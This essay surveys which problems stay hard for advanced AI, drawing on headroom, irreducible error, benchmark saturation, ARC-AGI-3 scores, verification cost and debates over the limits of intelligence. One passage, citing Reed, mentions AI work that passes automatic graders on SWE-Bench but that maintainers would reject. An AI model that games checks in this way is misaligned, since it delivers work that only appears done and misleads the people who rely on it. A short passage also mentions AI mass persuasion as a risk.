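# Which problems stay hard for advanced AI: physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and open-world strategy

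## What does it mean for AI to run out of room on a task?

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), AI has run out of room on a task when a smarter system would do it no better than existing systems. Addition is an example, because a pocket calculator already gives the right sum. As far as anyone can tell, there is still room to improve at proving new theorems. Most tasks people care about lie between these two, and writers on AI disagree about where. Some expect AI to come close to the best possible performance on most everyday tasks, with only a few domains staying hard: physics, chemistry, biology, psychology, and strategy among people who can change the rules as they go.

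In 2026, the economist Noah Smith wrote on the blog Noahpinion that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics, but would be about as good as any bright person at suggesting where to get lunch. Smith expects AI to surpass Tao at mathematics, but thinks it may never get much better than thoughtful people at choosing restaurants, because there may be no room left for improvement.

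### Headroom, returns and saturation

*Headroom* is the gap between current performance on a task and the best performance possible with the same information and equipment. *Returns to intelligence* measure how much results improve when reasoning improves and everything else stays fixed. A task has reached *saturation* when further gains in intelligence barely improve results.

A little notation helps. Write P(i) for the result that a reasoner of intelligence i gets on some task, with data and tools held constant, and C for the highest value that P can reach however large i becomes. If i₀ is the best intelligence available today, then

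headroom = C − P(i₀),

and the returns to intelligence are the slope of P at i₀. Nobody has a good unit for i, so this is bookkeeping more than measurement. It's still useful, because it keeps C apart from perfection. Someone who must call a fair coin before the toss, and knows nothing else about it, will be right half the time. C is 50%, and a child who always calls heads has already reached it. The mistakes that remain at C are the *irreducible error*, the part of the outcome that the available information doesn't settle.

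C also changes when the information or tools change. A better microscope raises the ceiling on what a biologist can work out, even if the biologist's ability stays the same. P can plateau below C and then rise again when someone finds a new method, so a task on which progress has stalled may still have plenty of headroom.

### Too easy, too hard, or wide open

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform humans at nearly everything. It defines a superintelligence as a reasoner with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as one likes, which still has to obey the laws of physics. The essay grants that there are reasons to believe the assumption. Machines already beat people at some tasks, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if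 humans were near the maximum possible intelligence.

Heninger and Johnson pointed out that AI may have little room to outperform humans on a task for two reasons. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Their example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful player. Or the task may have a "low ceiling", meaning it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Their standard example is weather. Simulations of the atmosphere predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on local historical climate records. Heninger and Johnson attribute this to chaos, in which tiny measurement errors rapidly grow into large forecast errors that greater intelligence cannot prevent.

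They mention only in passing that many other tasks still have ample headroom, since low ceilings were their subject, but these tasks deserve more attention. Chess was one for centuries. The best human players were very good but still far below the ceiling, and computers eventually surpassed them. Engineering has plenty more, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists several, such as making a numerical program run faster or giving an AI model its final rounds of training. A system that beats an expert at tasks like these may still have most of its possible improvement ahead.

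The claim that a problem will stay hard for AI can mean two nearly opposite things. Predicting today whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given afternoon next spring will stay hard because the ceiling is low, and a forecaster twice as intelligent would hardly improve the forecast. An unsolved problem in mathematics may stay hard because the headroom is large. An answer exists, or a proof that there is none, but finding it takes more thought than anyone has yet managed, and a mathematician twice as intelligent might solve it. Such a problem is *intelligence-heavy*, meaning that better reasoning with the same data and equipment would still change the result a great deal.

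A prediction that biology will stay hard is not very informative until its author picks one of these meanings, and the right one may well differ from one biological problem to the next. Some low ceilings could also rise. Heninger and Johnson allow that better measurements would extend reliable weather forecasts slightly, and for less chaotic problems a new instrument might raise the ceiling a lot.

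Poor performance can mean either a low ceiling or large headroom. If a system scores 5% on a task, the best possible score could be 6% or 100%.

### A finished test and a finished task

Researchers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. They call a benchmark "saturated" when the best systems' scores bunch together at the top. Saturation describes the test, but people easily take it to mean that AI has no room left to improve at the task.

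*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when statistics can't reliably separate the leading models, and those models score close to the highest level anyone has observed. If the models bunch together well below any plausible ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation instead. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index runs from near 0, when the leaders are well apart, to 1, when they tie.

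A hypothetical example shows that the saturation index can be high even when models score poorly. Akhtar and colleagues' formula discounts a test of 10,000 questions to an effective 100. If the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index is about 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If the top model scores 40% and the fifth 38%, the index rises to about 0.92, which they class as very high, even though the models fail most of the questions. They acknowledge that clustering at low scores doesn't mean the task has been solved. They add that clustering near the ceiling can reflect real mastery when a benchmark is a valid measure of a clearly defined ability, though that condition is demanding. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 had high or very high saturation.

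The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small video games played on a grid of coloured cells. Each game changes only when the player acts. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal, so they have to explore to work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then win. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten ordinary people who tried it could finish it. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%.

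By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Both scores came from an adapted setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the later figures for several developers' models.

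| Model | Period | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 0.2% | no score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | 0.5% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | autumn 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 81.2% | no score |

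The two setups differ in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. An earlier OpenAI model had struggled to learn during a game, partly because the test software discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the record. OpenAI's *How Two Settings Tripled Our ARC-AGI-3 Scores* reports that changing this tripled the score. So a low score can badly understate an ability. Memory of this kind is equipment, in the terms used above, and someone who wants to know what a model's reasoning can achieve should probably give more weight to the adapted score. The standard score is useful for comparing developers' models on equal terms.

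A test can stop measuring improvement before an AI runs out of room to improve, as the scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 shows. For each level of a game, the scorer divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the human took 10 moves and the AI took 100, the AI earns 1%. An AI gets only limited extra credit for beating the human on a level, and no game can count for more than 100%, so a system that needs half the human's moves on every level gets the same full score as one that needs a tenth. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting on the adapted setup, used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline and scored 98.6%. The formula doesn't take into account the fewest moves a perfect learner would need, so a score of 100% leaves no room for improvement on this test but doesn't show how much better a system could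 still get at learning unfamiliar games.

ARC Prize acknowledges that its test is narrow because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Faisal reports that a successor planned for early 2027 will target what the organisers call the "invention gap" with tasks that need new ideas.

The same confusion can arise over mathematics. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. The test had run out of room, but mathematics still had unsolved problems. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had already begun to collect problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve and whose proposed answers a program can check.

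The speed of this progress should make anyone cautious about naming problems that will stay hard. ARC Prize's staff design such tests for a living, and before the launch they guessed that humans and machines would continue to differ in efficiency, meaning the number of moves a player needs, but that guess proved wrong after about six months.

### Why forecasts depend on it

As of December 2026, the strongest public AI systems are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first and second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, and an OpenAI system settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Another model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that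 had stood for 87 years. Models also write software, do scientific computing and operate ordinary computer programs, though not flawlessly. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task.

If AI has more room to improve on some tasks than on others, its benefits will arrive at different times rather than all together. On tasks where AI is close to the best possible performance, the benefit comes early, and later gains are in how much work can be done at a given price. Smith argues that building more data centres lets more AI agents work in parallel, which can raise output a good deal even if no single agent out-thinks a capable person. On problems that depend heavily on intelligence, the benefits arrive over a longer period, as each stronger generation of systems solves some that the last one couldn't. Where even the best possible performance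 is low, a cure or a forecast has to wait for new observations, and in some cases it will never come.

Some dangers of AI also require more capable models than others. Breaking into software is an early danger. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so attackers with such a model would not need to wait for a smarter one. Precise control over people may be much further off. Heninger and Johnson argue that if parts of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely and for long. That unpredictability offers less protection against mass persuasion, because a system that can write to a hundred million people doesn't have to predict any one of them well if it needs only a small fraction to respond.

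## Why might most everyday tasks stop rewarding more intelligence?

The argument that most everyday tasks will soon stop rewarding extra intelligence has no single author. Several writers arrived at versions of it in 2025 and 2026. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had parts of it in 2017, when he wrote that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Put together, the argument runs like this:

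1. The information available on a task limits how well anyone can do it, however intelligent they are.
2. On most everyday tasks, skilled people already come close to that limit.
3. So a more intelligent AI will do those tasks only slightly better than skilled people do.
4. On a minority of tasks, skilled people are still far from the limit, and there more intelligence will keep paying off.

The third step follows from the first two, and few people dispute the first. People mostly disagree about whether skilled people are close to the limit.

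### Where the argument comes from

On Noahpinion, Noah Smith treats intelligence as the ability to extract information from data. Any body of data contains only so much information, so even a model with infinite computing power would eventually have extracted all of it. Smith's remark that Terence Tao has no special gift for choosing lunch rests on this idea. Smith also raises the possibility that people are already near the maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data, forming judgements from them and explaining them in words.

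The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* summarizes his definition as how efficiently a system acquires skill on unknown tasks. By this definition, if two players end up equally good at a game, the one who needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one who needed a million. In posts from March 2026, which Smith quotes, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that a given amount of experience can yield only so much skill. He compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where more work hardly changes the ball once it is nearly a sphere. He allowed that individual people aren't quite at the bound. He also expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of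 those from external tools.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the most notable limit on human ability is speed. Chess rewards fast sequential calculation, so machines win easily, and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Most work doesn't need that kind of speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to far outperform people on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. On many others, they expect high "irreducible error" because the outcomes are partly random, with human performance "essentially near that limit". Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against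 their own interests.

Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who describes human knowledge as sparse facts with reasoning filling the space between them. In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, that space is smooth and answers are easy to check, so AI can fill it extremely well. In complex systems the space is less smooth and a reasoner runs short of facts, and Sosin writes that better reasoning "doesn't produce new facts".

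These versions disagree about where more intelligence will stop helping. Smith expects it to happen in matters of taste and judgement. Sosin is mostly worried about complex systems, and lists everyday administrative work among the things AI reasoning handles best. If Sosin is right, much of biology should stay hard because the facts are missing, and a smarter model shouldn't change that much.

### How irreducible error works

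Suppose that an event has a true chance of 70%, and that nothing anyone could know beforehand would narrow this further. A forecaster who has to answer yes or no does best by always saying yes, and will be right 70% of the time on average. No forecaster can beat that. Someone who says yes a fraction q of the time is right

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

of the time, which is largest when q is 1. Saying yes to 70% of such events may feel more reasonable, but it gives only 58%.

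Forecasters often state probabilities instead of answering yes or no. A common way to mark them is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a stated probability p, the average score here is

(p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% is off by ten percentage points but has an expected error of 0.22, so better judgment could reduce it by only 0.01. The fact that a fairly good judge has almost nothing left to gain on a noisy task is a large part of why it is plausible that most everyday tasks stop rewarding more intelligence.

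The same holds for a program that sorts images into categories. DataEval's *Performance Limits*, a guide for people who build such programs, describes the lowest achievable error as a property of the data and not of any model, so a larger model can't get below it.

But Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that error is irreducible only relative to the information available. They separate true randomness from errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which research could in theory remove. Suppose a new poll splits the 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. A forecaster who says yes to the first group and no to the second will be right 75% of the time instead of 70%, without having become more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they write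 that irreducible error is not fixed for all time and that better polling leads to better forecasting.

But suppose the clue separating the two groups was already in the old data and nobody had noticed it. Then the improvement from 70% to 75% would come from better reasoning, and anyone who had called the remaining 30% irreducible would have been wrong. Until someone finds such a clue, we can't tell whether a task has a hidden pattern or no pattern left to find.

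Mathematics is among the minority of tasks that keep rewarding more intelligence, because the axioms already determine whether a given statement follows from them.

### How hard do the hardest tasks get?

If a minority of tasks stays hard, a lot may depend on how hard the hardest ones are. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a model around that question in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They use it to study what happens to wages and output as the world approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can.

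They break work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computation a machine needs. Adding numbers in a spreadsheet takes very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal, even though people find it easy. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and this limit rises exponentially, as computing power has for decades.

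In one version of the model, complexity has no upper limit. The share of tasks that only people can do then shrinks by a constant proportion each year:

share left after t years = share left now × e^(−λgt).

Here g is the growth rate of the frontier, and λ measures how quickly tasks become rarer as complexity rises. Korinek and Suh start the share at about 39% and set λg to 0.01 a year, so it halves about every 69 years but never reaches zero. In the other version, complexity has an upper limit, for instance because the human brain has finite computing capacity. The frontier passes that limit on a definite date, and from then on machines can do everything people can.

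| Scenario | Upper limit on complexity | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | None | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages rise with it |
| Baseline AGI | Frontier passes it after 20 years | Wages grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Frontier passes it after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | None, but machines take over many tasks early | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

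Korinek's plainer account, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), calls the distribution of complexity the key difference between the scenarios. But wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people. In this model, workers earn more than machines only while they are scarce. That scarcity ends once machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Beyond that point there isn't enough human-only work for everyone, so some people compete directly with machines, and wages fall to match the return on capital. With equal capital and labour, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten times as much capital as labour, at about 91%.

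An endless supply of hard tasks doesn't guarantee good wages either. Capital has to build up fast enough to keep labour scarce, and a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, can prevent that. When Korinek and Suh added such a resource to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years. Some of the remaining tasks may also have little to do with intelligence, since society might prefer human priests and judges.

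The baseline model assumes that results level off near human quality, so it can't be used to test whether they do. Once a machine can do a task, a unit of capital produces exactly as much as a unit of labour and does the job no better. The model also covers only tasks that people can already perform, so machines could take over all human work without solving the open problems of physics.

### Are skilled people near the limit?

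For most tasks nobody knows the limit on performance, so engineers often estimate it from how well people do. *Understanding human level performance*, a lesson in an online deep learning course, uses the example of reading medical images to teach students to treat human error as an estimate of the lowest error any system could reach. This estimate is useful for building a classifier, but it only shows that the lowest possible error is no higher than the best human's, and it could be much lower. Using the estimate to prove that people are near the limit would be circular, because it already assumes they are.

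In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 AI Futures Project reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think human performance has reached that minimum, or even that there is one human level. The best person in a village usually loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world, and better tools and methods then raise the record again, so it would have been wrong to treat any of these champions as the limit.

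Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit, since human ability includes training and tools and improves along with them. They think what matters is how much calculation a task needs. Forecasting, in their view, needs little compared with chess, so trained teams with simple software can extract nearly all the predictive information from the data. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their position harder to test. If AI counts as one of people's tools, people with AI need never do much worse than AI alone, because they can defer to it. Their two concrete predictions avoid this problem by allowing people only simple tools. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, says those predictions have failed or soon will.

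A ceiling on performance can also be far above the human level. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey notes that the best chess engines have levelled off somewhere above 3,500 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, while the best people seem to stop around 3,000. A player with a 500-point lead can expect to score about 95% of the points in a match. Howey thinks intelligence in general may well have a limit, but he expects it to be some multiple of the human level.

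Even highly trained people can leave room for improvement at a routine task. Radiologists train for years and read a great many mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, but they still miss cancers that AI can help them find. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published results in *The Lancet* from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and had no more false alarms. AI support therefore reduced the share of cancers missed by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, using the same kind of image.

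So even two trained radiologists were some way from the limit, though how far is less clear. Some of the remaining 19.5% of cancers may have been invisible on the image or started growing after it, and no reader could have found those. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because finding more cancers at screening raises the detection rate even if some of the extra ones would never have harmed anyone. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are probably a better sign of what screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which would have been useful even without a gain in accuracy.

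People seem to be close to the limit in some skills. Chin and Burge (2020) studied how people judge the speed of moving things. Different objects moving at the same speed cast different images on the eye, so some error is unavoidable. Chin and Burge worked out how much by analysing natural images, allowing for the biology of the eye, then compared this with people's performance in experiments. Their results suggest that the computations people perform are nearly optimal. The argument about everyday tasks would benefit from more evidence like this, where the limit is estimated independently of the performance being judged.

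Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* gives a reason to expect such a result in perception. Natural selection has had a very long time to improve ancient skills that help survival, chiefly seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is too recent for that, and managing large organisations is more recent still. As one signal among many, Epoch AI suggests looking at how far the best people are ahead of the typical person with the same amount of training. A small gap hints that evolution has already made most of the possible improvements, while a large one, as in mathematical research, hints at plenty of room for more.

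By that test, people seem to be near the limit at catching a ball but not at running a company. Choosing lunch is harder to judge. Friends who know each other's tastes all do it about equally well, which is consistent with there being little room to improve, but it could also mean that nobody has tried very hard to do it better.

### Longer tasks

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

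This shows that progress hasn't stalled, but it is limited evidence about whether tasks top out, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's horizon could keep doubling until the model could do everything a skilled person can, without doing any of it better. METR also found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. That finding is more relevant, but those are mostly software tasks, where Smith and Sosin already expected AI to excel.

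Long tasks expose a gap in the argument. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such jobs. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step more than doubles the share of jobs finished. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job that the worker can finish half the time. A mistake is less likely to ruin a real job, since people and models can notice and fix it. Still, a day's work made up of easy tasks may keep benefiting from improvement long after performance on each task seems to have reached its limit.

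*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that even small intellectual advantages can lead to large practical ones and can compound quickly.

### Towell's objection to Chollet

The most detailed reply to Chollet is Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (April 2026). Towell accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, as does *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the same book's website. He also accepts that learning efficiency has a theoretical optimum, and he thinks people are close to it. The optimum he has in mind is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones. But he denies that this makes human intelligence nearly optimal in general.

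Towell's first reason is the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no algorithm is best across all possible problems. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, which forces them to compress what they know into simple models. Towell argues that this worked well for the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small group or planning a few steps of tool use, but works badly for problems with hundreds of interacting variables.

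I don't think the theorem carries much weight alone.

It averages over every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, and nobody needs to solve most of those. Chollet could answer that the real world mostly has the kinds of regularity that human minds handle well, so Towell needs examples of real problems that lack them.

Chollet says that people can make up for a small memory with external tools, but Towell replies that a notebook only stores things. Someone can write down 500 variables but still relate only about seven of them at a time, so they would miss a pattern that shows up only across all 500. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each part of a protein affects many others at once, and people with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades without solving it.

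Smith makes a similar case against Chollet. He argues that AI can use "cloud laws", his term for regularities too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human language and made little progress. Language models then learned to write fluently without anyone finding those principles. If economies or turbulent air work the same way, even large groups of clever people would be at a disadvantage to AI, because they can share what they know only through conversation.

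AlphaFold is good evidence that data people already have can contain patterns they can't find themselves. It learned from protein structures that experimenters had published over decades and that anyone could have studied. But people built AlphaFold, so Chollet could count it as one more external tool. Predicting protein shapes is also not an everyday task. The example therefore supports the claim, which all sides accept, that a minority of tasks leaves a large gap, but it does little to show that ordinary work does too.

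When Towell wrote, people were still well ahead of AI on Chollet's ARC tests, and he counted this in Chollet's favour. By September, however, GPT-6 Astra was finishing the games of ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many moves as the human baseline. This is evidence against Chollet's view, because a saving that large would be surprising if people were already close to the best possible learning efficiency. But the model had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so if that training is counted, it learns much less efficiently than a person.

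Speed also complicates such comparisons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, but its lead collapsed when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length.

### What each side would have to show

To show that more intelligence no longer improves results on a task, Chollet, Smith, or Narayanan and Kapoor would need an estimate of the best possible result that doesn't come from watching people do the task. Without one, they could give several generations of increasingly strong models the same information that skilled people have, and show that results level off near the human score on a measure that allows higher scores. They would have to do this for a broad sample of ordinary tasks, because their claim is about most of them.

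Towell and Alexander would need to find ordinary tasks on which AI clearly beats trained people who have the same information and enough time. The mammography trial comes fairly close, although radiologists were still involved in the better-performing group. AI's lead would also have to keep growing as models improve, because a single jump past the human level could happen even if there were a ceiling just above it.

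Both sides would have to agree beforehand on which tools the people may use. If AlphaFold counts as a human tool, then people solved protein structure prediction and Chollet's claim still holds, but if it counts as a competitor, people did much worse than it did.

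## How can one tell in advance which problems will stay hard?

Comparing AI with skilled people shows how much room for improvement a task had, but only after someone has built the AI and run the comparison. A forecast needs signs that anyone can check beforehand. Most proposed signs concern what a problem requires besides thinking, such as new data, time, or a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

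### What intelligence can run short of

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), starts from an idea in economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once the planes run out. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks intelligence works the same way. He offers a guess at five things that limit what more of it can do:

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
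2. The need for data. Particle physicists have invented plenty of theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
4. Constraints from humans. Laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's habits all slow change down, sometimes for good reasons.
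5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

These obstacles make a problem hard in different ways. Missing data and chaos limit what any reasoner can achieve. Slow experiments delay reaching that limit but don't lower it. Human constraints can keep a good answer from being used.

Suppose a project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster finishes the thinking in about two weeks, but the experiments still take six years. Making the AI even faster could save at most those two weeks. Making it cleverer might save more, if it finds a way to learn the same thing from half as many experiments.

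### Is the evidence already in?

Amodei's list says what can go wrong but doesn't sort problems into kinds. The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering (MICDE) has proposed a way to do that, working with OpenAI and two American national laboratories, Los Alamos and Argonne. MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* is a planned public register of open scientific problems that AI could solve without any new observations. It divides problems into three "regimes":

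- In Regime A, existing data and theory already contain the answer, and what's missing is the reasoning. Someone has to notice an overlooked mechanism, prove a conjecture or analyse old data in a better way.
- In Regime B, scientists have a model they trust, and the work lies in searching a huge number of combinations for one that does what they want. These problems are compute-limited.
- In Regime C, the existing data don't determine the answer, or the models aren't good enough to trust. These problems are measurement-limited, and the Atlas leaves them out.

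An earlier version of the MICDE proposal divided problems into two groups, those "waiting on the world" and those "waiting on the decision" to attack them and pay for the computing.

One sign that a problem is limited by measurement is that two different answers fit everything anyone has observed. If two theories of particle physics predict the same result for every experiment so far, a cleverer physicist can't tell from those results which is true, but might still find a contradiction in one of them or think of a cheap experiment that would distinguish them.

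Regime A is much harder to recognise from outside. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but as Amodei points out, they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. They still needed experiments to make it work, but for much of that time the field probably lacked an idea more than it lacked data, and hardly anyone realised this.

A problem's regime also doesn't indicate how much thinking it needs. MICDE took its inspiration from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, which need no new observations. Thomas Bloom's database listed 1,217 of them in July 2026 and marked 555 as solved. One large AI effort to find formal proofs attempted 353 open problems and settled nine, or about 2.5%.

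### The price of checking an answer

To enter the Atlas, a problem needs a stated question, a known form for the answer and a way to verify the answer. *The Verifier and Nature*, a chapter of an online survey of AI's uneven abilities, treats verification as the main criterion. It argues that most sciences have always had enough ideas but too few ways to find out which were right, and that AI is making ideas easier to produce much faster than it is making them easier to check.

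The chapter ranks four fields by how hard it is to check an answer. Mathematics comes first, because software can check a formal proof easily and with certainty. Chemistry has simulations and laboratories, which are reliable but expensive. In fundamental physics, nobody can run the decisive experiments, because they need energies beyond the reach of any instrument. The author puts biology last, because experiments on living things are slow and noisy, and the organism may change while researchers study it.

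A rough calculation shows why the price matters so much. Suppose each answer that an AI proposes has a chance p of being right, and each check costs c. On average it takes 1/p attempts to find a right answer, so the checking costs c/p. Take an AI that is right once in 10,000 attempts:

| Kind of check | Assumed cost of one check | Average cost of finding a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Running a proof checker | 1 cent | $100 |
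| Making and testing a compound | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Running a clinical trial | $10 million | $100 billion |

An AI that is nearly always wrong can still be very useful in mathematics, but it would be useless for choosing drugs to test on patients.

Noisy tests make a problem harder. Suppose one candidate in a thousand works, and a test passes every good candidate but also 5% of the bad ones. For each good candidate that passes, about 50 bad ones will too, and researchers will need a second, better test to separate them.

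### Practice

A verifier can be completely reliable and still come too rarely to learn from. A presidential election settles who is better at winning presidential elections, but it happens once every four years. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, therefore asks whether an AI can practise a task and get real feedback. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.)

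Reed argues that AI models become good at what they have had the chance to practise. Programming is unusual because the internet is full of actual code. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions, commentary and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of chess games. His example is the board game Dominion, which Claude can write about convincingly but doesn't play very well.

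Reed doubts, for two reasons, that an AI could learn to solve such problems by practising in simulations. First, an AI that trains against an imperfect simulation can't tell whether it is getting better at the real task or only at the simulation. Something like this has happened in programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on the benchmark SWE-Bench. Second, some of the data doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they have had the chance to buy it, so nobody can build their choices into a simulator.

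Reed's argument seems too strong for tasks with quick feedback. GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people needed, but those games respond immediately to every move. A company that chooses the wrong strategy may not find out for five years, and by then many other things will have changed. His criterion probably works best for problems like this.

### Mathematics as a test case

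The Riemann hypothesis would have been near the top of any ranking of problems by how hard people find them. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years.

The question looked much more promising by the other criteria. It was stated exactly, no law ruled out an answer, and finding one required no observations or slow experiments. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, also provided an excellent verifier, and an AI can practise against it as often as needed.

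On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), it was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, and came without an ordinary paper. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day by running several proof checkers.

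Before the Riemann proof, *The Verifier and Nature*, whose latest mathematical examples date from early 2026, ranked mathematics first among the fields where AI would go furthest. It also predicted that people would keep choosing the direction of research, because no program can check whether a question was worth asking. The Riemann proof fits this second prediction fairly well. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

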